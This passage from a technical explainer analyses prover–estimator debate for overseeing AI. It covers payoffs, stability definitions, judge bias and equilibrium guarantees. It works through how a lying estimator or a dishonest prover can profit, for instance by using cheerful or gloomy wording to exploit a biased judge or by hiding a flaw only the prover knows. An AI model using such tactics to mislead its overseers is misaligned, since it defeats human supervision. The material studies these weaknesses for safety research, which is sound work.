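The guaranteed amount shrinks quickly with depth. With $\rho = 3$, it is 1/9 for one level, 1/27 for two and 1/81 for three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the resulting training signal with that of ordinary recursive debate in which the opponent picks subclaims at random. With nine subclaims per claim and three levels, such an opponent may find a single false leaf in only one debate out of 729. In prover–estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows in proportion to $\rho^d$, which is 27 here.

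A larger $\rho$ would admit more fragile arguments, but would lower the reward. The guarantee fails if fragile arguments are admitted while the reward stays high. Suppose only five of the nine studies are good, so that a single failure overturns the majority, while the payments still use $\rho = 3$. The estimator reports 0.6. If the prover bets "too low", the estimator says that exactly one of the five good studies is false, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The probability of a majority drops to 0, so the prover loses 0.2 at the consistency check. Each good study has a marginal probability of 0.8, so the prover wins back only 0.2 at the leaf. If the prover bets "about right" instead, the estimator tells the truth about the studies and pays nothing more. Either way, the estimator profits from lying, because the prover, though honest and right, is left with the initial payment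 of $0.6 \times 1/9$, or 0.067, instead of 0.111.

Setting $\rho$ to 5 would fix this, because if five good studies each fail with probability $\varepsilon$, their failures overturn the majority with probability at most $5\varepsilon$. The honest prover would then earn 1/25 in a one-level debate and 1/625 in a three-level one.

### A judge with a systematic bias

The argument relies on the judge being right about the leaf. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as always finding claims with a positive tone probable and those with a negative tone improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks among them, so it controls the tone. The estimator could try to predict the judge's answers instead of the facts, but a biased judge's answers may contradict each other. Steiner concluded that the prover could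 force such a contradiction and then catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself.

Steiner was responding to the simplified version, in which the judge also rules on consistency, but the trap works under the corrected rules too. Suppose the judge would accept all nine claims if the prover described the nine studies cheerfully, and reject all nine if it described them gloomily. The estimator must state its first probability before it sees the wording. If it reports 0.5, the prover bets "too low" and words the claims cheerfully.

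If the estimator now predicts the judge and gives every claim a probability of 1, its probabilities make a majority certain. It loses $1/3 \times 0.5$, or 0.167, for contradicting its first report. If it sticks to 0.5, it has to doubt claims that the judge will accept. It loses least by saying that five random claims out of the nine fail together half the time. Each claim then gets 0.722, and the estimator loses 0.278 at the leaf, so it does better to contradict itself. Adding the initial payoff of 0.056, the prover receives 0.222 whether or not the drug works, twice what an honest prover receives from an honest estimator. Any other first report is worse for the estimator, because the prover chooses the wording after hearing the report.

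The protocol's guarantees assume that this situation can't arise, so it doesn't contradict them. The soundness proof assumes that applying the combining rule to correct answers to the subclaims gives the correct answer to the claim above. Li and colleagues explicitly require this in their own protocol for every split the combining rule accepts. If the rule rejects a split, the debater who proposed it loses. With a judge who reacts to tone, the same claim comes out true under one accepted split and false under another, so no first probability is right for both.

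Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that accepted splits have this property. That might catch crude cases of loaded wording, but it helps less against a bias that the checkers share with the judge.

The estimator can predict some of the judge's biases and keep its probabilities consistent from the main claim down to the subclaims. For example, the judge might trust every study from a famous laboratory, however the prover describes it. The estimator then loses no more than an honest estimator would, but the debate rewards the wrong answer.

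In a reply to Steiner that covers both cases, Irving described debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation in which people would judge every leaf of the tree. Whether the full computation would be safe, even with small disturbances, is a separate question from whether training by debate leads to one of its safe versions. A systematic bias can break the full computation whatever the debate rules are. Irving called this "a big issue". As an example, he noted that many organisations plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, and that people like to believe a new safety scheme will work.

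So the reply largely concedes the point. It also refers to a possible partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which, and lets the opponent overrule the judge on up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover wins exactly when its argument survives errors on that share of questions. For example, if the opponent could overrule the judge on one of nine studies, an argument would need at least six good studies to survive.

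It is unclear which set of questions is used to measure the share that the judge gets wrong. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could ask the judge a very different set of questions, and the judge might get most of them wrong. The prover with the cheerful wording does something like this.

The opponent has to settle in advance which answers it would overrule, because otherwise it could adjust its objections to each debate. In practice, it can't list these answers for every possible question, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of the opponent, which answers each time whether it would overrule the judge. A random sample of questions shows whether the copy objects too often. But the copy would have to think through a great deal before the debate starts. Building it up gradually as the debate moves down the tree is difficult, because the judge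 can face overlapping questions in different branches.

A reader asked how to measure the judge's error rate on questions without known answers. One suggestion in the comments was to give some of the questions to teams of experts with more time. Another was to raise the permitted share until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. The second method measures how much protection is possible while the debates remain useful, which may be less than the judge's error rate requires.

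How to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated was still an open problem in 2026. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks. They doubt that existing protocols, including debate, can supervise these tasks, because the protocols have no good way to handle correlated errors. Prover–estimator debate partly addresses this, since the estimator can use its joint distribution to represent nine studies as either all right or all wrong. But if the agreed combining rule treats nine studies with the same hidden flaw as independent evidence, the estimator has no move that challenges the rule.

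## How an estimator can be uncertain without losing

In prover–estimator debate, the prover gains almost nothing on average from an obfuscated argument if the estimator puts the right amount of doubt on each subclaim.

### Twelve subclaims, one of them false

Suppose a prover defends a false claim with twelve subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither has any idea which. The judge can check any of the twelve directly.

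The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. Its joint distribution over the subclaims puts 1/12 on each of the twelve combinations with exactly one false subclaim, and 0 on the other 4,084. Each subclaim then has a marginal probability of 11/12.

The prover has answered yes, and the program draws a yes with probability 0, so the initial payment is 0. The consistency payment is also 0, because the combining rule always returns the estimator's first probability, which is 0, no matter how the prover bets. The rule returns 0 because every combination the program can draw contains a false subclaim.

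At the leaf, the prover picks a subclaim. If it bets "too low", it gains 1/12 when the subclaim is true and loses 11/12 when it is false. It picks blindly, so its average payment is

$$\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{12}-\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{11}{12}=0.$$

If it bets "too high", the gains and losses swap places and the average is still zero.

Here the prover can guess the direction of the error correctly eleven times out of twelve by always betting "too low", so Brown-Cohen and Irving are a little loose in describing its guesses as no better than a coin flip. The prover still averages zero because it gains little from each right guess and loses a lot on each wrong one. If the rules gave it 1 point for the right direction and took away 1 for the wrong one, it would average about 0.83 points for an argument it knows to be flawed.

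A second layer of obfuscation doesn't help the prover, because the estimator can spread its doubt over the new parts in the same way.

The result depends on what the prover knows. If the prover can tell that the false subclaim is among the first six, it can pick one of the last six, bet "too low" and gain 1/12 every time. An estimator with the same knowledge would give the first six subclaims 5/6 each and the last six 1, which would return the prover's expected gain to zero. So the estimator has to know as much about the flaw's location as the prover does, but it doesn't have to find the flaw.

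### Indistinguishable from the truth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition. Let $x$ be everything the estimator has in front of it: the question, the current claim and its probability, and the new subclaims. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that $x$ comes from, and $z$ a combination of truth values. The function $g$ puts probability 1 on the true combination, and $h$ gives the estimator's joint distribution. A test $f$ takes $x$, a combination and the estimator's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. For a class of tests $\mathcal{F}$, the estimator's distribution $h$ is $(\delta, \mathcal{F})$-indistinguishable from the truth if every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

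$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu,\; z \sim g(x)}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu,\; z \sim h(x)}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big] \right| < \delta.$$

In words, no test has noticeably different averages on true combinations and on combinations drawn from the estimator's distribution.

For the twelve subclaims, one test might return 1 if the first subclaim is false and 0 otherwise. Its average under the estimator's distribution is 1/12. Its average under the truth is the share of questions on which the first subclaim is false, which is also 1/12 if the errors are spread evenly across the subclaims. Another test might return 1 if exactly one subclaim is false, and its average is 1 under both the estimator's distribution and the truth. An estimator that treated the subclaims as independent, each with an 11/12 probability of being true, would pass the first test but fail the second, because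 it would give only a 38% probability to exactly one being false.

The definition is a variant of outcome indistinguishability, an idea from research on predictions about individual people. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell which it received.

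A program can pass even if it gives every patient the wrong probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes. The estimator's 11/12 is also wrong for every subclaim, since each subclaim is either true or false.

Ordinary calibration is the special case of outcome indistinguishability with the simplest tests. Multi-calibration requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group in some collection, for example among claims about small studies and among claims about large ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that multi-calibration is essentially equivalent to outcome indistinguishability when the tests may use the prediction for the case at hand. Debate needs tests of this kind, because the prover sees the estimator's probabilities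 before it picks a subclaim. The estimator therefore has to be calibrated within every group of claims that the prover can recognise, but not within groups that the prover can't recognise, such as the false subclaims.

Dwork and colleagues also study a board that can see a file and then run the program on other patients, which makes the program's task of passing much harder. Against tests of size $s$, a program of size $O(s/\delta^2)$ is ordinarily enough, but if each test may also make $m$ such queries, their construction grows to $s \cdot m^{O(1/\delta^2)}$. They show that some increase is unavoidable if counting cliques in a graph is as hard as it seems. Queries made before the board sees the file don't have this effect. By analogy, a prover may study how the estimator behaves in advance, but the guarantees for debate would not cover a prover that tried out variants of its subclaims on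 a copy of the estimator before betting.

### Correcting guesses until no test works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists by describing how to build one using online gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, each in response to the latest error.

1. Give each of the $2^q$ combinations the same probability, for every question.
2. Look for a test whose averages on the truth and on the current guesses differ by at least $\delta$. If there is none, stop.
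3. If the test averages higher on the truth, add a small multiple of its value to the probability of each combination. If it averages lower, subtract it.
4. Move to the nearest set of probabilities that are not negative and sum to 1, and go back to step 2.

For the twelve subclaims, the first guess gives each of the 4,096 combinations the same probability, so every subclaim gets 1/2. A prover could gain 0.417 on average by betting "too low" on any subclaim. The test that returns 1 when exactly one subclaim is false also shows that the guess is wrong, since its average is 0.3% under the guess and 100% under the true distribution. Suppose each correction adds 0.005 to each of the twelve combinations for which this test returns 1. Step 4 then subtracts a tiny amount from all 4,096, so the twelve gain about six percentage points in total per correction. After 17 corrections they hold all the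 probability, 1/12 each, which is the distribution from the example.

The procedure can't go on forever. Measure the distance between guess and truth by adding up the squared differences over all combinations and averaging over questions. A correction with step size $s$ changes this distance by at most

$$-2s\delta + s^2\,2^q.$$

The first term is the progress towards the truth, which is guaranteed because the test found a gap of at least $\delta$. The second allows for overshooting. Step 4 never increases the distance, because the truth is a valid set of probabilities. With $s = \delta/2^q$, each correction reduces the distance by at least $\delta^2/2^q$. The distance starts below 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use steps that shrink over time and get the same bound up to a constant, $O(2^q/\delta^2)$.

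The finished estimator is the initial guess plus a list of corrections. To answer a question, it applies the corrections in order, evaluating one test on each of the $2^q$ combinations for each correction. This takes $O(2^{2q}/\delta^2)$ evaluations regardless of how hard the subclaims are, so the estimator can be small even if finding the false subclaim is computationally infeasible.

The exponential growth in $q$ comes from writing out a joint distribution. Cryptographers face similar growth when they imitate $\ell$ secret bits so well that no test of size $s$ can detect the imitation. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) gives a bound of $O(s \cdot 2^{5\ell}/\varepsilon^2)$ on the computation needed for a test advantage of $\varepsilon$, and the two earlier bounds it lists are also exponential in $\ell$. *Beyond Bernoulli*, by Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), has a different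 construction whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of combinations. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this computation also grows with the complexity of the debaters, which for a neural network means the number of weights. With nine subclaims, the construction would remove a factor of 512 from the computation but add a factor in the billions for a large model.

### What a dishonest prover can earn

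To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix a prover and build an estimator whose probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth at every split under a set of tests. The tests are small computations that may call the prover's functions. They include calculating the prover's payments, which depend only on what the prover sees, how it bets and which combination the program draws.

In each round, the program computes the consistency payment using a combination drawn from the estimator's distribution. Using the true combination instead would change the average payment by less than $\delta$, because the payment is one of the tests. With the true combination, the combining rule returns the true answer to the current claim, and the payment compares this answer with the probability that the estimator gave the claim one level up. The prover chose that claim and the direction of its bet,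 but these choices are also part of a test, so the prover gains less than $\delta$ from them on average. The prover therefore expects less than $2\delta$ from the round. The leaf payment is small for the same reason.

What remains is the initial payment of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. On average, the random bit matches the prover's answer about as often as the prover is right. Write $A(x)$ for the prover's answer, $L(x)$ for the correct one and $\eta$ for the sum of the small errors. The prover's average payoff is then at most

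$$\frac{P[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

This bound holds even if the prover's splits are far more fragile than the agreed $\rho$ allows.

In a three-level debate with $\rho = 3$, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/81 ≈ 0.0123. A prover that is right on 90% of questions earns at most 0.0111 plus $\eta$, so the bound guarantees that the honest prover earns more only if $\eta$ is below 0.0012. In general, to rule out a prover that is wrong on a share $\gamma$ of questions, $\eta$ must be below $\gamma/\rho^{d+1}$. If $\eta$ is as large as $1/\rho^{d+1}$, even a prover that gets every question wrong might earn as much as an honest one.

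### The cost with nine subclaims

A smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound its size by

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. The size counts the gates of a circuit, and each gate may call the prover.

With nine subclaims per claim, $q\,2^{3q}$ is $9 \times 2^{27}$, or about 1.2 billion. For a question of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters), with three levels and $\rho = 3$, $\eta$ has to be 1/8,100 to equal one hundredth of the honest payment. The bound is then about $7 \times 10^{20}$, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, while the full tree has only 729 leaves.

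Adding levels to the tree doesn't change the comparison. Each extra level divides the honest payment by $\rho$ and so multiplies $1/\eta^2$ by $\rho^2$. Here $\rho^2$ is 9, and each level also multiplies the number of leaves by 9. For the bound to improve on an exhaustive search of a deep tree, $\rho^2$ must be smaller than $q$.

Wide splits can satisfy this condition, but they make the other factor, $2^{3q}$, very large. Li and colleagues give the example of 99 papers, two thirds of which support a claim. This argument is very stable, with $\rho$ about 4, so $\rho^2$ is about 16, well below 99. But $2^{3q}$ is about $10^{89}$.

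Splitting a claim into fewer subclaims at a time makes $q\,2^{3q}$ much smaller. If nine subclaims must all be true, the prover can first divide them into three groups of three, which adds a level but reduces $q\,2^{3q}$ from 1.2 billion to 1,536. A majority vote is harder to divide. If five of nine studies support a drug, and the three groups contain three, one and one of those five, only one group has a majority in favour, so a vote among the groups would go against the drug.

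These numbers are upper limits from one construction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the estimator's size has a matching lower limit, and a trained network might be far smaller. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that an estimator of practical size exists.

### An estimator that nobody can build directly

The algorithm "cannot be run", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, because each correction compares the guesses with the true answers to the subclaims. If the debaters had those answers, they wouldn't need the debate. The algorithm proves that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one by other means.

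The procedure from Dwork and colleagues can learn from past cases, because a hospital eventually finds out which patients survived. But in a debate, the only outside information about the subclaims is the judge's answer at the leaf. The estimator has to learn everything above the leaf from payments that depend on its own probabilities.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the example with twelve subclaims, if the seventh is false on a particular question, a prover that always picks the first subclaim and bets "too low" is certain to gain 1/12. It loses on questions where the first subclaim is the false one. The guarantee therefore allows large errors on a small group of questions. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the estimator's probability for a subclaim can be off by 0.5 on every question in a group that the prover recognises, as long as the group makes up less than 2% of questions.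 Such errors matter little for a training signal, but a lot for someone relying on the result of a single debate.

By October 2026, Li and colleagues had published a protocol that doesn't need an average-case analysis. In July, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the new protocol, had written that they believed such an analysis was necessary for the same class of problems. In the new protocol, the opponent first checks that a split is not too fragile, then picks a subclaim at random with probabilities that it computes from the combining rule. On every question, the protocol catches a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 3$ and $d = 3$ levels, that is at least one debate in 27.

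The opponent in that protocol plays the same way against every prover. The estimator can't, because its corrections come from tests that use a particular prover's functions, so a new prover may require a new estimator.

### The prover moves first

This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, then picks its best reply. In prover–estimator debate, the prover is the leader. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount $\alpha$ by switching strategies, given that the estimator always replies to the prover's choice.

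Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium the prover answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. They set $\eta$ to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and require $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\eta$. The conditions on the honest prover's knowledge and on its splits may each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions.

The proof compares two payoffs. Suppose the equilibrium prover is wrong on a share $\gamma$ of questions. By soundness, the estimator has a reply that holds it to $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, and the estimator's actual reply is at most $\alpha$ worse. If the prover switched to honesty, it would earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. In equilibrium, this can't be more than $\alpha$ better than what it already has, so

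$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}} - \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta + \alpha.$$

Rearranging gives $\gamma \le 2\varepsilon + (\eta + 2\alpha)\rho^{d+1}$, which is less than $5\varepsilon$.

With $\rho = 3$, three levels and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions. For this to hold, the conditions on its knowledge and its splits can each fail on at most one question in 8,100, because the prover can lose far more in a single bad debate than the 1/81 it usually gains. Training also has to bring both players to within about 0.00012 of their best payoffs. If the payoffs of single debates have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 660,000 debates just to measure an average that precisely.

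Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times after each prover update, so that the prover always trains against an estimator close to its best reply. They add that the prover's average payoff then shows whether training has worked, since only a mostly correct prover can get close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$. This holds only if the estimator is in fact close to its best reply, because a dishonest prover can get as much or more against a weak estimator.

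Li and colleagues see the dependence on the prover's strategy as a weakness. In their protocol, honest play is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, and they argue that training towards such an equilibrium is much more stable and tractable.

### A flaw that only the prover can find

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Gurkenglas asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the example with twelve subclaims, the prover would take the false one to the judge, bet "too high" and gain 11/12. An honest prover in a one-level debate with $\rho = 3$ gains 1/9, about an eighth as much.

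Irving replied that the protocol assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, for example because they are the same language model. Gurkenglas had not seen this assumption stated anywhere. Irving was surprised that the paper didn't contain the word "heuristic", and explained that its authors had taken similar debaters for granted for years. If the two models are similar and the estimator can look at the prover's thoughts or context, Irving expects that the prover can't hide things from it. This no longer holds if the prover is a stronger or very different model. Any such protocol needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows.

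In the proof, this guarantee holds because the estimator can call the prover's functions. Suppose the prover knows that the seventh subclaim is false. If the estimator gave that subclaim a probability of 11/12, the prover would pick it and bet "too high". The estimator can use the prover's knowledge by first running a copy of the prover, seeing how it bets, and lowering the probability until the prover would no longer gain anything from that bet.

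This works because a strategy in the formal model is a fixed function, so a copy always does what the original would do. Language models are less predictable. A prover could plant an error while working out its subclaims, and a copy without access to that reasoning might fail to locate the error. Dwork and colleagues describe the same problem for medical predictions, which can pass every test based on one description of a patient and fail when the tester has a more detailed one. So the estimator may need access to the prover's reasoning as well as the same weights.

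Barnes doubted that the result changes much about obfuscated arguments, even when the debaters share their knowledge. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related protocols, asked whether this was because the estimator guaranteed by the proof might be too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes replied instead that the original problem was to tell certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, which soundness alone doesn't do.

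## The stability condition in debate

An honest prover can count on its reward in prover–estimator debate only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause only limited errors about the claim above them, with the limit set by the number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability one way in June 2025 and another way in July 2026, and some arguments are stable under only one of the definitions.

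### The 2025 definition

In the 2025 protocol, the estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a conditional probability, which could depend on how the earlier subclaims had come out in the program's random draw. Write $p_i(z_{<i})$ for the probability that subclaim $i$ is true given the earlier outcomes, and $q_i(z_{<i})$ for a second set of such probabilities. A split was $(\varepsilon,\rho)$-stable if

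$$\left|p_i(z_{<i})-q_i(z_{<i})\right|<\varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i, z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \left|P_p[M_D(z)=1]-P_q[M_D(z)=1]\right|<\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $p$ stands for the truth, so each $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and $q$ stands for the estimator's probabilities. The definition required $\rho$ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink as they moved up the tree. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator that assigns 90% probability to each subclaim should assign, say, 95% to the main claim.

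A majority vote over nine good studies easily meets this condition. If each study has a 10% chance of failing, regardless of whether the others fail, then five or more fail less than 0.1% of the time. But two claims that must both be true don't meet it, because a 10% doubt about each becomes a 19% doubt about the conclusion. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what kind of claim might lack a stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition excludes every structure in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The definition also excluded the simplest decomposition in the 2025 paper, which checks a long computation by claiming that its first and second halves are both correct.

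The limit of 1 on $\rho$ came from the proof. The honest prover ignored errors up to $\varepsilon$ and followed the estimator's largest error down the tree until the remaining errors were all at most $\varepsilon$. At that point, the estimator's probability for the current claim was off by more than $\varepsilon$, but its probabilities for the subclaims implied a value within $\rho\varepsilon$ of the truth. The two values therefore differed by at least $(1-\rho)\varepsilon$. The prover's reward came from this gap, which might not exist if $\rho$ were 1 or more.

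### The 2026 definition

In a footnote to the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report an error in the main theorem of the earlier one. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities. Let $z^*$ be the true combination of truth values and $D$ any joint distribution that an estimator might state. A split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every $D$,

$$\max_i \left|P_D[z_i=1]-z_i^*\right|\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \left|P_D[M_D(z)=1]-M_D(z^*)\right|\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

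The lying estimator from the debate about nine studies shows how much this changes. It said that the six good studies might fail in pairs and gave each a marginal probability of 0.8, so each marginal is off by 0.2. If it has to give conditional probabilities in order, it can reach a case where the first study has failed and the next four have not. Under its claim that failures come in pairs, the sixth is then certain to fail, so its conditional probability for that true subclaim is off by 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the 2025 definition covered only estimators that keep every conditional error below 0.2, so it put no limit on this one. Estimators that meet the definition can overturn the majority with a probability of at most about 34%, compared with 60% for the lying estimator.

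With marginals, $\rho$ is at least 1 for any rule whose answer can change, because an estimator can always say that, with probability $\varepsilon$, all the studies share a fatal flaw. Every marginal is then off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the conclusion is off by exactly $\varepsilon$. The corrected protocol doesn't need errors to shrink, because its payments grow from level to level by the same factor $\rho$ that limits how fast errors can grow.

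The corrected definition allows fragile arguments, but guarantees the honest prover a smaller reward for them. Two claims that must both be true have $\rho = 2$, so checking a computation by repeatedly halving it now qualifies. A computation of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings, which reduces the guaranteed reward, $1/\rho^{d+1}$, to 1/2,048. Barnes's objection was right about the 2025 definition, but under the corrected one it applies only to the size of the reward.

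The corrected theorem gives a much better guarantee for sturdier arguments. The 2025 rules reduced the payments by a factor of $\varepsilon(1-\rho)/4$ per level. A majority with six good studies out of nine meets the old condition with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\rho = 1/2$, which makes the factor about 1/267. Over three levels, the old theorem guaranteed an honest prover about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, while the corrected theorem guarantees 1/81.

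Readers therefore need to know which version of stability a text describes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a report on training language models with the protocol, describe a stable split as one that is "s-supported". In the 2025 paper, this term meant that $s$ independent pieces of evidence back every human judgement, which is one way to obtain stability, not the condition itself. To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou also had a model check each leaf several times and took a majority vote. This makes the verdict on a leaf more reliable, but it doesn't change how much an error about one subclaim affects the claim above it. Li and colleagues write that the stability of prover–estimator debate is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity. That equivalence holds for the 2026 definition but is not found in the 2025 one.

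### Computing ρ

Fractional block sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how many of a function's inputs an algorithm must look at. Take a combining rule $f$ and a combination of truth values $z$. A sensitive block is a set $B$ of subclaims such that reversing all of their truth values together changes the answer of $f$. Each sensitive block gets a weight $w_B$, and the fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that satisfies one constraint:

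$$\text{maximize } \sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B\ge 0 \ \text{ and } \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1 \ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

So no subclaim may belong to blocks with a total weight above 1.

With six good studies out of nine, the smallest sensitive blocks are pairs of good studies, because the majority is lost if two of them fail. There are 15 such pairs, and each good study belongs to five of them. Giving each pair a weight of 1/5 uses up every good study's allowance, and the total weight is $15 \times 1/5 = 3$.

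To confirm that 3 is the maximum, we can solve the dual program, which puts weights on subclaims:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0 \ \text{ and } \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

The total for any solution of the first program is at most the total for any solution of the dual. A weight of 1/2 on each good study satisfies the dual, because every sensitive block contains at least two good studies. These weights also total 3, so the optimal value of both programs is 3.

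The weights in the first program describe the best way for an estimator to lie. If we multiply each $w_B$ by $\varepsilon$ and read the result as the probability that exactly the subclaims in $B$ are wrong, the constraint says that each marginal is off by at most $\varepsilon$. These probabilities sum to the probability that the conclusion is wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each pair gets a probability of 0.04, which is the lie the estimator told about the nine studies. Conversely, if an estimator's marginals are each off by at most $\varepsilon$, dividing the probabilities it gives to each set of wrong subclaims by $\varepsilon$ produces weights that satisfy the constraint. The smallest $\rho$ for which a split is $\rho$-stable is therefore its fractional block sensitivity.

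When a conclusion needs a majority of nine studies to be good and exactly five are, each good study is a sensitive block by itself. All five can have a weight of 1, so the value is 5. With a majority of $k$ good studies, the value is $k/(k-4)$, because it takes $k-4$ failures to overturn the majority. When a conclusion needs nine claims to be true and all nine are, each claim is a sensitive block and the value is 9.

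| Argument with nine subclaims | Failures that overturn it | $\rho$ | $\rho^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must be true | 1 | 9 | 6,561 |
| Majority, five true | 1 | 5 | 625 |
| Majority, six true | 2 | 3 | 81 |
| Majority, seven true | 3 | 2.33 | 30 |
| Majority, eight true | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Majority, all nine true | 5 | 1.8 | 10 |

Li and colleagues give the value 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are true, but the value for six good studies out of nine is 3. With many studies, the majority is lost when the share of good ones falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This requires a sixth of all the studies to fail, which is a quarter of the good ones. If each good study fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the majority can then fail with probability up to about $4\varepsilon$. With nine studies, a sixth would be one and a half, but a study can't partly fail, so two must fail,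 which is a third of the six good ones. With 66 good studies out of 99, 17 must fail, and the value is $66/17$, or about 3.88. With 666 out of 999, it is about 3.99.

Sensitivity depends on the truth values as well as the rule. Nine claims joined by AND have a sensitivity of 9 when all are true but only 1 when at least one is false. An error can make a false conjunction come out true only if it affects all the false parts at once. Showing that a chain of reasoning contains a false step is therefore much easier than showing that the chain holds, provided the prover knows which step is false.

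Splitting a long conjunction into smaller ones doesn't make it less sensitive. If nine claims joined by AND are split into three groups of three, $\rho = 3$ at each step, but there are now two levels, so the overall sensitivity is still $3 \times 3 = 9$.

### A true claim with twelve necessary subclaims

The guarantee for honest provers fails if an argument is more fragile than the agreed $\rho$ allows. Suppose a true claim depends on all twelve of its subclaims being true, and they are. The judge can check any one of them directly. The correct value of $\rho$ is 12, but the agreed value is 3, so the protocol's stated guarantee for an honest prover is at least 1/9.

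The estimator reports a probability of 0 for the main claim. It also reports that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. A good estimator would report the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument with one hidden error, and the initial and consistency payments are both 0, as in that case. At the leaf, the prover picks any subclaim and bets "too low". The judge finds the subclaim true, and the prover gains $1 - 11/12 = 1/12$.

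The honest prover gets only this amount, which is less than 1/9. An honest estimator would have given the prover the full 1/9, so the estimator gains by lying.

The estimator can do better still by reporting 1/4. The initial payment is then worth $1/4 \times 1/9 = 1/36$ on average. If the prover bets "too low", the estimator says as before that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover loses $1/3 \times 1/4 = 1/12$ at the consistency check and wins back 1/12 at the leaf. If the prover bets "about right", the estimator tells the truth about the subclaims and pays nothing more. Either way, the prover is left with 1/36, a quarter of what it was supposed to receive under the protocol.

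Setting $\rho$ to 12 fixes this. An estimator that reports 0 would still lose 1/12 at the leaf, while an honest one would lose only 1/144. But the honest prover's guaranteed reward is then also 1/144 after a single level.

### Why soundness doesn't need stability

A dishonest prover can't exploit a fragile split in this way. The proof of completeness has to cover every false estimate, so it needs a limit on how large the error about the main claim can be when the errors about the subclaims are small. The proof of soundness needs only one good estimator, and it can use one whose joint distribution is indistinguishable from the truth under tests that include the combining rule itself. On average, the rule therefore gives almost the same answers on the estimator's combinations as on the true ones, however sensitive the rule is.

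In the obfuscated argument with twelve subclaims, for example, the AND rule is as fragile as possible, but the estimator's joint distribution still gives exactly the right answer for the main claim without relying on stability.

Brown-Cohen and Irving accordingly describe stability as an assumption needed for usefulness and not for safety. This is accurate for the soundness bound, which keeps a dishonest prover's reward low even when its arguments are fragile. But training may still fail without stability. The result that a prover in equilibrium answers most questions correctly assumes that honest arguments are stable on almost all of them. Where they aren't, an honest prover may earn no more than a dishonest one, in which case it has no incentive to be honest.

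### Truth values and random checks

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 uses the dual program directly, and no participant states a probability. After the prover answers the main question, each level proceeds as follows.

1. The prover splits the current claim and marks every subclaim as true or false. If the combining rule, applied to these marks, doesn't return the answer that the prover is defending, the prover loses.
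2. The opponent computes the fractional block sensitivity at these marks by solving the dual program. If it exceeds the agreed $\rho$, the prover loses.
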